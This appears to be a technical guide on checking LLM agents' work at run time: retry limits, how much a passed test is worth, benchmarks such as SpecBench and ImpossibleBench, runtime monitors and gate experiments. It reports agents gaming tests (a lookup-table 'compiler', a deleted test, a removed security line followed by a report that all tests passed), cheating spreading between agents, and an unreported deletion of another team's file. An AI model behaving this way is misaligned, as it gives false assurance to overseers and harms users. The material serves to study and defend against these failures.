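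The rule needs no estimates of *α* and *β*, which makes it a sensible default for a new agent. For code, the harness can compare test results instead of votes. A repaired version should replace the earlier one only if it passes a test the earlier one failed and still passes every test the earlier one passed. This comparison is easy if the harness saves each version. If the version it keeps failed the original check, the agent still can't build on it.

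### When to stop and hand over

Lee suggests a limit of six or seven retries, because every group of tests that succeeded did so within seven. But in the group that took seven, the system deleted a test. Only five groups succeeded without a deleted test, and the slowest of those took six retries, so there is little evidence for any particular number. A limit of three or four is a reasonable place to start, because the fifth round achieved little in Wu and colleagues' test. The developer can then record how often each successive attempt succeeds and adjust the limit.

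A retry limit shouldn't be the only way to stop a loop that can't succeed. In Lee's study, 113 consecutive reports contained no test that could run, because the harness couldn't extract any code from the model's replies. The system retried up to 16 times in a single report. Advice about the application couldn't have fixed the problem, but checking that the test file existed would have exposed it immediately.

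If the agent keeps trying variations of the same idea, the harness can clear the conversation and give the model only the original problem. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) calls this a fresh start, and times it by how quickly the model's earlier debugging attempts lost effectiveness. The restart doesn't add to the fixed limit of six attempts. An agent in the middle of a long task should probably keep a few notes through the restart, since Yu and colleagues got better results from rollback with notes than without.

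Put together, the procedure looks like this:

```
after_failure(work, check, request):
    if the last accepted version used to pass this check and now fails:
        wait and rerun the check, without calling the model
        if the accepted version still fails: HAND OVER (environment)
        if the new work now passes: ACCEPT

    if the check contradicts the request:
        HAND OVER (disputed check)           # leave the check unchanged

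    if the verifier often rejects good work:
        get a second, independent verdict
        if the work is probably right: HAND OVER (disputed verdict)

    best = work
    while repairs remain and there is new information to return:
        work = model repairs best, given the new information
        if work passes every required check: ACCEPT
        if work is better than best: best = work
        else: UNDO work

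    HAND OVER (unresolved), with best and the evidence
```

The undo step can't reverse a message or a refund, so the harness should check its log of outside actions before each retry.

Handing over one step doesn't have to stop the whole task. The agent can *abstain*, which means it leaves the step undone and reports this, then continue with work that doesn't depend on that step. If a validator blocks the refund for the lamp, the agent can still cancel order 1050 and tell the customer that a person will look into the refund. In the price task, `cart_total` depends on `parse_price`, so the agent has to leave `cart_total` alone until someone decides what `parse_price` should return.

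The person who takes over needs a question they can answer without reading the whole trajectory. For the dollar test, the agent could ask, "You asked for cents, but `test_five_dollars` expects 5 for a $5.00 item and the new code returns 500. Should I change the test?" The harness should attach the output of the failed check, the best version so far, a short list of what the agent tried, and any outside actions it completed. If a reviewer and an agent still disagree after the last permitted round, UT Austin recommends handing over the exact point of disagreement and warns that reaching the round limit "does not certify" the work.

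Some failures recur in new tasks. Osmani gives the example of an agent that repeatedly fails a test for user data in log files. The developer can add a rule to the agent's standing instructions, or a hook that blocks the mistake before the test runs.

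## When a passed check does not mean correct work

The table of passes in the first section showed that a pass from the same verifier is much weaker evidence of correct work when the agent is often wrong. A short formula gives the exact probability that work that passed is correct, and shows how retries and better tests affect it.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a share *p* of the agent's attempts is right. The verifier accepts wrong work at rate *f*, its false acceptance rate, and rejects right work at rate *r*, its false rejection rate. Of all attempts, a share *p*(1 − *r*) is right and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and passes anyway. Accepted work is therefore right with probability

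*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong work (*f* = 0.2) and rejects 5% of correct work (*r* = 0.05), and the agent is right 60% of the time, accepted work is right with probability 0.57/(0.57 + 0.08), or 88%. That probability falls to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.18), or 35%, if the agent is right only 10% of the time.

The formula is easier to use with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by (1 − *r*)/*f*, which is 4.75 here. At *p* = 0.6, the odds go from 1.5 to 1 before the check to about 7 to 1 after it. Halving *f* doubles the multiplier and raises the probability that passed work is right from 88% to 93%. Eliminating false rejections raises the multiplier only to 5, which leaves that probability at about 88%.

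*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects measured error rates from 58 studies of verifiers used in training language models. The last two columns below show the formula applied to three of them.

| Verifier of maths answers | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right, *p* = 0.6 | Accepted answers that are right, *p* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
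| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 79% | 22% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 98% | 77% |

The first two rows come from the same benchmark. The third comes from tests in which researchers made wrong answers by altering right ones, and these errors may be easier to catch than natural mistakes. The 100% also slightly overstates how well rule-based checkers do in general. For example, one checker in the survey accepts answers that are off by one whenever the right answer is 10,000 or more.

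A verifier's error rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. In one study in the survey, a verifier with no reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% after the model producing them became stronger. That makes *f* 0.83, so even if the verifier never rejected a right answer, a pass would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 1.2. A developer who upgrades the agent's model should measure the verifier's error rates again.

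The developer can estimate the share of accepted work that is correct without estimating *p*, *f* and *r* separately. They can closely examine 50 pieces of accepted work. If 44 are right, the estimate is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 76% to 94%.

### Retrying until something passes

When an attempt fails a check, a harness can discard it and request another. This produces more accepted work, but work that passes is no more likely to be correct than it would be without retries.

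Let *A* be the chance that any one attempt passes, which is the denominator of the formula above. If attempts are independent, the first pass comes on attempt *k* with probability (1 − *A*)ᵏ⁻¹*A*. The probability that the first pass comes on attempt *k* and is right is (1 − *A*)ᵏ⁻¹*p*(1 − *r*). Dividing the second probability by the first gives *p*(1 − *r*)/*A*, which is the original formula and does not depend on *k*.

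For the agent that is right 10% of the time, 100 tasks would end like this:

| Attempts allowed | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Nothing accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.5 | 18 | 72.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 41 | 38 |
| 10 | 33 | 63 | 4 |

Making ten attempts instead of one more than triples both the number of correct results and the number of wrong ones, and the harness can't distinguish between them.

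Retries look even worse when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time on half its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, with the same verifier. Work that passes on the first attempt is right 83% of the time. Most of the easy tasks are then finished, so the second attempts go mainly to hard ones. Work that passes on the second attempt is right only 57% of the time, and on the third, 40%. The harness should record how many attempts each accepted step took, so that steps that passed on the third try can be checked more carefully.

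Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each of several models on HumanEval and used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier. They then ran a much larger test suite to see which accepted programs were right. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. One wrongly accepted function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they used only whole numbers.

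Weaker models also produced more of these false acceptances than stronger ones, which limits how much resampling can help them. If a strong model is right on 90% of its first attempts, and a weak model's accepted programs are right 85% of the time, no number of retries will let the weak model match the strong one. Several models in the study could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries.

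How many retries are worthwhile depends on how much harm a false acceptance does. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, a program that passes is worth accepting only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. In the mixed example above, that means stopping after the first attempt. At the same ratio of harm to benefit, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation were free. If the harm is large enough, the best limit for a weak model is zero attempts.

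The models are old, the programs are short, and a few tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. The study also covers only fresh attempts. A repair guided by a failure message can be better than a fresh attempt, which raises *p*. It can also raise *f*, because the message describes what the check tests for, which may not include everything the user wants.

### Large programs that pass small tests

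*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents can satisfy a test suite without satisfying the specification behind it. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which exercise one feature at a time. Held-out tests combine those features in ways the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test might use all three in one query. The benchmark measures the gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

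Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the harness searched for solutions. Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Still, size predicts the gap only weakly (R² = 0.21), since some small programs have features that interact awkwardly and some large ones divide easily into parts.

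In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Locking the test files would not have prevented this, because the agent did not need to change them.

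Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The harness chose the table instead because it ranked candidates by visible score. Following the previous section's advice to keep the best earlier version would have meant keeping the wrong one here.

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to any gap above zero, which is too strong because deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected. Far more often, the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

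Ordinary bugs would produce some gap even without gaming. If a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and a held-out test needs three features at once, the program will pass about 86% of those tests (0.95³), a gap of nine points.

The motive makes no difference to an agent about to build on the database, because the pass was false either way, but it does affect which remedy might work. More visible tests might help an honest agent that lacked information, and the researchers tried adding tests that combined features. The gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Some of these combinations are probably just hard to program, and adding tests doesn't make them easier.

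Longer runs did not reliably close the gap either. In a related experiment in the paper, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured only the program's speed, while the real goal was to speed up training of a whole AI model that used it. The gap between success on the visible score and success on the real goal grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

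Occasionally asking the agent to review its own history for signs of gaming gave erratic results. The share of cases in which only the visible score improved fell from 78.5% to 61.5% when the review had a 15% chance of happening after each step, but it didn't fall when the chance was 10% or 20%. There's no obvious reason why 15% should be special, so the drop may not be reliable.

### Tests that contradict the task

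ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al.) alters tests so that every correct program fails them. This makes *r* = 1, so the formula gives zero and every pass is a false acceptance.

Stronger models generally cheated more on these impossible tasks but had smaller gaps on SpecBench. The two results are compatible. Most SpecBench gaps come from bugs, and stronger models write fewer bugs. Passing an impossible task requires finding an exploit, and stronger models may be better at that too.

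*SpecGuard* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, still cheated on 81% of altered tasks from SWE-bench. One agent working on such a task removed a line that resets a user's session identifier, a security defence that the task explicitly required it to keep. The agent then reported that all tests passed.

The system uses three models to find conflicts between a task's description and its tests before the agent starts. The first reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a small program in Lean. The second translates the tests into Lean. The third matches the two, and Lean checks whether they disagree. In one task, years must have four digits, so year 1 should appear as "0001", but the altered test requires "001". The Lean program returns "0001", and Lean certifies that no program following the specification can pass the test.

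With GPT-5.6 Sol doing all three jobs on 349 altered tasks, the system compared with a model judge as follows:

| | Lean-based system | Model judge, majority of five votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Task wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts, but it never answered "inconclusive", so it passed every conflict it missed. For a gate, answering "inconclusive" is a much safer mistake than passing a conflict. It is also sometimes the correct answer, because 51 of the altered tests concerned behaviour that the task description never mentioned.

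The reliability of a conflict verdict also depends on how common conflicts are. If one task in 20 contains a conflict, the system's 57% detection rate and 6% false alarm rate mean that only a third of its conflict verdicts are correct. That justifies sending the task to a person, but not deleting the test. A Lean certificate is stronger evidence, though it still depends on the translation of the task into Lean. In a manual audit of 60 certificates, 52 were judged faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious.

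Conflicts also arise by accident. According to OpenAI, tests that come with a change to an open-source project can be too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm that particular change rather than to accept any correct solution. *SpecGuard* tested its system on 22 real conflicts collected from GitHub. The system found nine, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve.

### How often agents cheat, and how cheating spreads

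When an honest solution is available, the best current models rarely cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each agent cheated. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, but a check that measured only free space would have passed.

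These rates differ from *f* because an agent that almost never cheats can still make many ordinary mistakes that pass the check. Published rates of cheating may also be too low. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search trajectories for cheating, and describes its figures as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

An agent's behaviour also depends on what its teammates have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed the test or report the fault. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted.

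Rejecting cheats reduced further cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, a model reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is about as good as a verifier gets. Of 172 agents that then saw cheats in the shared record, nearly all labelled as rejected, 59 (34%) still cheated. That is well below 94% but several times the rate for agents working alone. The agents may have learned from the record not only that cheats were rejected but also how to pass the faulty test, which every correct program failed.

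The experiments suggest some cheap precautions:

- The harness can leave rejected code out of the record that other agents read, and keep only the reason for the rejection. Vaid did not test this directly, but cheating was low when the record was empty and the instructions did not say that passing the tests meant acceptance.
- Agents can warn each other. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did.
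- The warning has to come early. Once the record had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.
- A new task should start in a fresh context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those whose first record had been empty). When a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

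Most of these experiments began with a cheat that Vaid planted, and all used programming problems with a faulty test, so they don't show how often such a chain starts in ordinary work. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Would maintainers accept patches that pass?

A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they consider more than any test suite checks. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

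The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A maintainer's verdict is therefore a noisy signal too. METR adjusts for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which raises 34% to 50%. After the adjustment, about half of the agents' passing patches would not have been merged.

Only some of the rejected patches were wrong. Some maintainers objected to code quality, such as a style that didn't fit the project. Others found that the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and in those cases the tests had accepted incorrect work. A style complaint can wait if an agent's later steps only need a function to return the right number. If the aim is a change that the project will accept, passing the tests is not enough, because maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed.

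Current agents would probably do better, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback from the reviewer, while human developers usually revise. Other conditions favored the agents. The maintainers ignored the projects' rules about including tests, and the original human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.

GitHub records show how often projects accept agents' work in practice, though they include pull requests that didn't pass tests. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. The share was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. One agent, Codex, wrote almost two thirds of the pull requests, so the averages mostly describe its work. Projects also sometimes reject pull requests for reasons other than the quality of the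 code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes and found that failed tests and incomplete fixes kept some from being merged, but so did timing and workflow.

### Causes of a weak signal

When accepted work turns out to be wrong, more tests of the same kind may or may not help, depending on why the signal was weak.

Work may pass its tests and still be wrong because the tests leave out part of the task. Claude Opus 4.6, with people supervising, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passes a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. It scored 83.3% on held-out tests from Zhao and colleagues. Nearly all of the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so adding more of them would not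 have exposed the fault. Similarly, a syntax check misses a query that runs but returns the wrong total, because it doesn't check the result.

A partial remedy is to list from the specification what the work must reject as well as what it must do, then write tests for both. Property-based tests cover more inputs, but they would miss this fault too if they generated only valid programs. New tests also need checking. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model wrote extra tests to close gaps in existing suites. 61.9% of the time, the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct patch. Running each new test on a trusted solution would catch such defects before the tests reach the agent.

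A second cause is that the agent wrote the check itself. An agent's tests can share its errors, as model judges can. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes by coding agents and found that the tests in most of the merged fixes also passed on the old, slow code. With such tests, *f* in the formula is close to 1 for a patch that changes nothing, so a pass is no evidence of a fix. Of 30 merged fixes, 9 produced no significant improvement or made the program slower.

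As in test-first repair, the harness can require the agent's test to fail on the old code and pass on the new code. For a performance fix, the test has to measure time or memory and repeat the measurement enough times that ordinary variation doesn't determine the result. Requiring the test to fail first rules out empty tests, but the test could still measure the wrong workload, so a person should choose the workload.

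Delay also weakens a signal, because the evidence arrives after the agent has moved on. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of the human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. When merged, the ones that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the rest. The clearest difference was their number of commits, which fits the earlier point about passes that come after many attempts.

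A check that must finish before the next step can't wait months for a result, but the developer can record which checks each change passed, link later fixes to the changes that made them necessary, and use those cases to write new checks. Changes that took unusually many commits can get a second review straight away. When the signal is noisy rather than late, as with the maintainers' reviews, including some known good work alongside the agent's provides a baseline for how strict the reviewers are.

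Finally, some work has no agreed measure. *Knowing When to Stop* (Li, 2026), written for the investment firm a16z, gives the example of an agent that has to improve an image until it looks better. The agent can always produce another version, and no test can show whether the new one is an improvement. As a partial remedy, Li suggests restating the task, for example by supplying a reference image or a list of dimensions, colours and layout rules. A validator can then check each rule, though an ugly image may satisfy all of them.

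Research judgement is harder to turn into checks. A harness can check that an experiment ran, that its numbers match the logs and that the analysis follows the plan. But good researchers disagree about whether a question was worth asking, and a model judge's score would hide that disagreement. It's better to let the agent check the parts that have answers and have two or three people judge the rest without seeing each other's opinions. If they disagree, the harness should record the result as undecided rather than as a pass.

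## How run-time checks differ from offline evaluation

Held-out tests, maintainers' reviews and later bug fixes can show that accepted work was wrong, but they come too late to help the run that produced it. A run-time check has to return a result while the agent waits, usually with much less information.

| | Run-time check | Offline evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the verdict arrives | Before the agent builds on the step | After the run has ended |
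| What the verifier may know | The request, the rules and the run so far | The whole run, an answer key, and anything people learn later |
| What the verdict can change | The current run | The next version of the agent, the verifier or the rules |
| Time allowed | Milliseconds to minutes | Hours or weeks |
| Cost of a false acceptance | Later steps rely on an error, or the harm is done | A bad agent looks good, and the developer may release it |
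| Cost of a false rejection | The agent reworks or abandons correct work | A good agent looks bad, and the developer may "fix" what already works |

### One booking, two verdicts

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Denver on 14 May. A search returns direct flights at $310 and $340, and a one-stop flight at $250. The agent proposes to book the $340 flight.

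A run-time check can compare this proposal with the request and the search results. The date and cities match and the flight is direct, but the results include a cheaper direct flight, so the gate rejects the booking before the agent pays. The check didn't have the right answer in advance, so it derived an expected price from the search results. If the search had missed a direct flight at $290, the check would pass a wrong booking.

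An offline evaluation starts after the agent has booked the flight. In a benchmark, the task's author has already written an answer key, such as one seat on the $290 flight, and the scorer compares it with the final database. This comparison reveals a wrong booking even if a bad search caused it, but too late to prevent it. An agent serving real customers can't be checked this way as it works, because customers don't supply answer keys. The early self-correction results had the same problem, since they relied on known correct answers.

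Comparing final states also misses violations of rules about the conversation, such as booking the right flight without the confirmation that the airline's policy requires. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of airline tasks in which 8–17% of the calls that changed records broke the policy even though the final state matched the answer key. A run-time check could have blocked any booking that lacked a confirmation.

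### Runtime verification

Computer scientists were checking running programs against rules long before LLM agents existed. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines *runtime verification* as the discipline that checks whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, traces the field's research community to a workshop that began in 2001. The central tool is a *monitor*, which reads the record of a run so far and returns a verdict. A monitor can work online, as the run unfolds, or offline, on a recording, and in both cases it needs a rule to check against but not the correct answer.

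Because a run in progress is incomplete, Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor needs three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. Three rules for the booking agent show why:

- "Never email a card number" becomes false if the agent emails one. It can't become true during the run, because the next step might break it.
- "Send the customer a receipt" becomes true when the agent sends one. It can't become false while the agent still has a chance to do so.
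- "Don't book before the customer confirms" becomes false if the agent books first, and true once the customer has confirmed.

The harness has to specify what happens after an inconclusive verdict. The agent can carry on under either rule, but under the second it shouldn't be able to end the task.

A developer can also try to prove before deployment that no run will break a rule. *Model checking*, one way to do this, examines every possible run of a model of the system. A monitor examines only the run that happens, but it checks the real system instead of a model that may be inaccurate. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, considers formal proof before deployment impractical for LLMs because their outputs vary, developers keep updating them, and nobody can fully inspect their reasoning.

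Dantas and colleagues found the same trade-off in their survey of 38 studies, of which 15 used checks before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards. AgentProof, a tool that checks workflows in advance, found that 55% of 18 fixed workflows broke a rule requiring human approval. It can analyse a workflow of 5,000 nodes in under a second, but an agent that chooses its steps as it goes has no complete workflow to analyse. A run-time monitor can handle such agents, but it can't check steps the agent hasn't proposed yet. For example, it might allow a non-refundable hotel booking before the agent discovers that every flight is full. A check of the whole plan could have required the agent to book the flight first. None of the surveyed systems checked whole plans for agents that choose their steps freely.

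Analysis before deployment can support run-time checks by showing whether a monitor will have enough information to work correctly. In Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), a fault is undetectable if a run that contains it looks the same to the monitor as a run that doesn't. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) demonstrates the problem with an agent that needed approval for an incident before publishing a report about it. With a full view, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando hid the incident numbers from the monitor that tracked approvals, it let through a report about one incident after approval for another. When that monitor could see the reports but not the approvals, it blocked both safe reports.

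Ferrando lists four conditions that must hold for a correct verdict to prevent harm: (1) every action with an effect must pass through the gate, (2) the gate must check the actual current state, (3) it must reject every forbidden action, and (4) the action must not run if the gate rejects it or the monitor fails. The second condition fails if two agents each see the same $400 left in a travel budget and both spend it. The fourth fails if the harness is *fail-open*, meaning that it lets an action proceed when the monitor crashes or misses its deadline. A *fail-closed* harness blocks the action instead, which is safer for payments but unnecessary for reading a timetable.

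### Four evaluators and 2,160 runs

In November 2026, Im compared several ways of judging the same runs. Two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Each agent did every task three times under each of four conditions, one without gates and three with them, for 2,160 runs in total.

Four evaluators then scored every run:

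- *Native scoring*, the benchmark's own method, compared the final database and required actions with the answer key.
- A model judge read the transcript, including the tool calls.
- The same judge read the transcript with the company's policy added to its prompt.
- A *boundary evaluator*, a few lines of code, compared whether the key expected any change to the database with whether one happened.

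The model judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a run twice, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of runs. When they disagreed, the judge was nearly always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed. Testing the judge only for consistency would not have revealed this disagreement.

To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict, then resolved their disagreements. For each run, they judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing the database. Im also tried stronger judges on these runs and gave them full transcripts, because the original judge had seen shortened ones.

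| Evaluator | Agreement with people on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

The forbidden changes included cancelling a reservation that the policy didn't allow the customer to cancel. In one such run, the conversation ended politely and the judge passed the run. Adding the policy didn't help the small judge, and it made the strong one reject most of the correct runs.

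The boundary evaluator's perfect score on forbidden changes follows almost directly from how Im defined them. Im counted a change as forbidden if people judged the decision wrong and the key expected no change, and the boundary evaluator fails every run with an unexpected change. But it caught only 24 of the 53 runs in which people judged the decision about changing the database wrong, while native scoring caught 40. In 25 of the 29 runs the boundary evaluator missed, the agent was supposed to change something and did, but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

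The boundary evaluator also couldn't serve as a gate in its present form, because it relies on the answer key to determine whether a change should happen. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request, but the type isn't enough, because some customers who ask to cancel are entitled to and others aren't. A gate would have to check the booking against the policy, as the refund validator does.

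Calling every run compliant would have matched the human labels on whether the agent had followed the policy 68.8% of the time, and no evaluator did better. Compliance was hard for people to judge too, and Im and a colleague agreed on only 74% of runs after a second attempt.

### Why the gates made no clear difference

All three gate conditions used GPT-4.1-mini, with the policy in its prompt, to check each change before the agent made it. The mildest recorded rejections but let the changes through. The second let the agent revise a rejected change up to twice, then let the last version through even if it was rejected again. Only the third blocked a change that still failed, and then ended the run.

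Im compared this strictest condition with no gates and found no significant effect on forbidden changes or on the boundary evaluator's overall pass rate. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 runs. Im's published counts imply 54 such runs with the strictest gates. They also imply that agents failed to make a required change in 36 more runs with these gates than without them. Either difference could be due to chance, but the totals are no evidence that these gates did more good than harm.

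A bug may be part of the reason. The verifier received a digest of the conversation that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, a customer asked to modify an order, which the policy allowed because the order was still pending. The order's status appeared at character 950, so the verifier rejected the change five times for lack of evidence. In another run, the digest omitted the messages in which the customer proved their identity. Im confirmed the bug in these two runs but didn't fix it and repeat the experiment, so how much it contributed is unknown.

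Missing evidence explains why the gates blocked valid changes better than why they let forbidden ones through. The table suggests that the second problem may come from GPT-4.1-mini, which served as the gate's verifier. When it judged finished runs with the policy in its prompt, it passed all 11 forbidden changes. Its prompt as the verifier was different, but a developer who had seen that result would not have chosen it for that role.

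The null result shows that these gates brought no reliable benefit to these agents, but they may still have had some effect, and other gates may work. Retail agents made only 2 forbidden changes in 240 runs without gates, so there was almost nothing to prevent. In the most promising comparison, airline tasks with the smaller agent, forbidden changes fell from 31 to 24 in 150 runs. A real reduction of that size would be useful, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance.

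### Measuring a verifier on labelled steps

A developer can test a verifier on recorded steps to find out whether it is weak before using it in live runs. Suppose people label 200 steps, using the full record of each run and an answer key if there is one, and find 50 wrong and 150 right. The developer then gives the verifier each step with only the information it would have had at that point, and compares its verdicts with the labels.

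| | Verifier passes | Verifier fails | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 wrong steps | 10 | 40 | False acceptance: 20% |
| 150 right steps | 141 | 9 | False rejection: 6% |

The 95% intervals are about 11–33% for the false acceptance rate and 3–11% for the false rejection rate. If the agent gets 90% of its steps right, the formula from the previous section gives 2.3% as the share of passed steps that are wrong. That share would be 1.3% if the false acceptance rate were 11%, and 3.8% if it were 33%. This range may be narrow enough for a formatting check but not for payments. Halving the width of the interval for the false acceptance rate would take about four times as many wrong steps.

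Wrong steps can be hard to collect. If only 3% of steps are wrong, people have to label nearly 1,700 random steps to find 50. Sampling more steps from failed runs can save time, but errors in those runs may be easier to spot than errors in runs that seemed to succeed. Choosing steps by the verifier's verdict also biases the sample unless people correct for it. At the extreme, a developer who reviews only rejected steps will never see a false acceptance.

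Two other problems can make the estimates look more certain than they are. Steps from the same task tend to resemble one another, so 50 errors from 5 tasks provide less information than 50 errors from 50 tasks. Im therefore resampled whole tasks when calculating intervals. The labels can also be wrong. Im and the colleague initially agreed on task correctness in 84% of runs and on the decision to change the database in 75%, so some of the verifier's nine false rejections may be labeling mistakes.

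### Replaying recorded runs

A developer can also run an existing monitor over whole recorded trajectories, which takes little compute because no agent has to run. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) did this with recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and other content an agent reads. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion.

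In replay, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o and 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0–37.8%). The first flag would have come before the final harmful call in 52% of the successful attacks and at that call in 18%.

A replay can also expose bugs in the monitor. Kekatos and colleagues' code searched for the letters "ack" as a sign of approval and found them in the names of unrelated Slack tools. It also wrongly classified some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Fixing these errors raised the share of attacks flagged from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of ordinary runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

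Replaying recorded runs can test a rule only if the recordings contain the evidence the rule needs. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so the approval rules flagged every action of the risky kinds. In τ-bench, 52.5% of 1,980 recordings contained the user's permission before a change. A rule that relied on recorded data did better on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It flagged a payment only if the recipient hadn't appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging all payments, this reduced flags on ordinary runs from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 ordinary banking runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

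Replay can't show what the agent would do after a verdict. Suppose a monitor flags step 12 of a 40-step recording. In a live run, the gate would block that step, and steps 13 to 40 might never happen. The agent could fix the problem, give up, repeat the request until it hit a limit, or look for another forbidden route, as the agents in Sah and colleagues' experiments often did. Kekatos and colleagues therefore treat the 29.3% as a measure of how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work. Some of those tasks would still succeed, for instance if the agent got the user's approval and continued.

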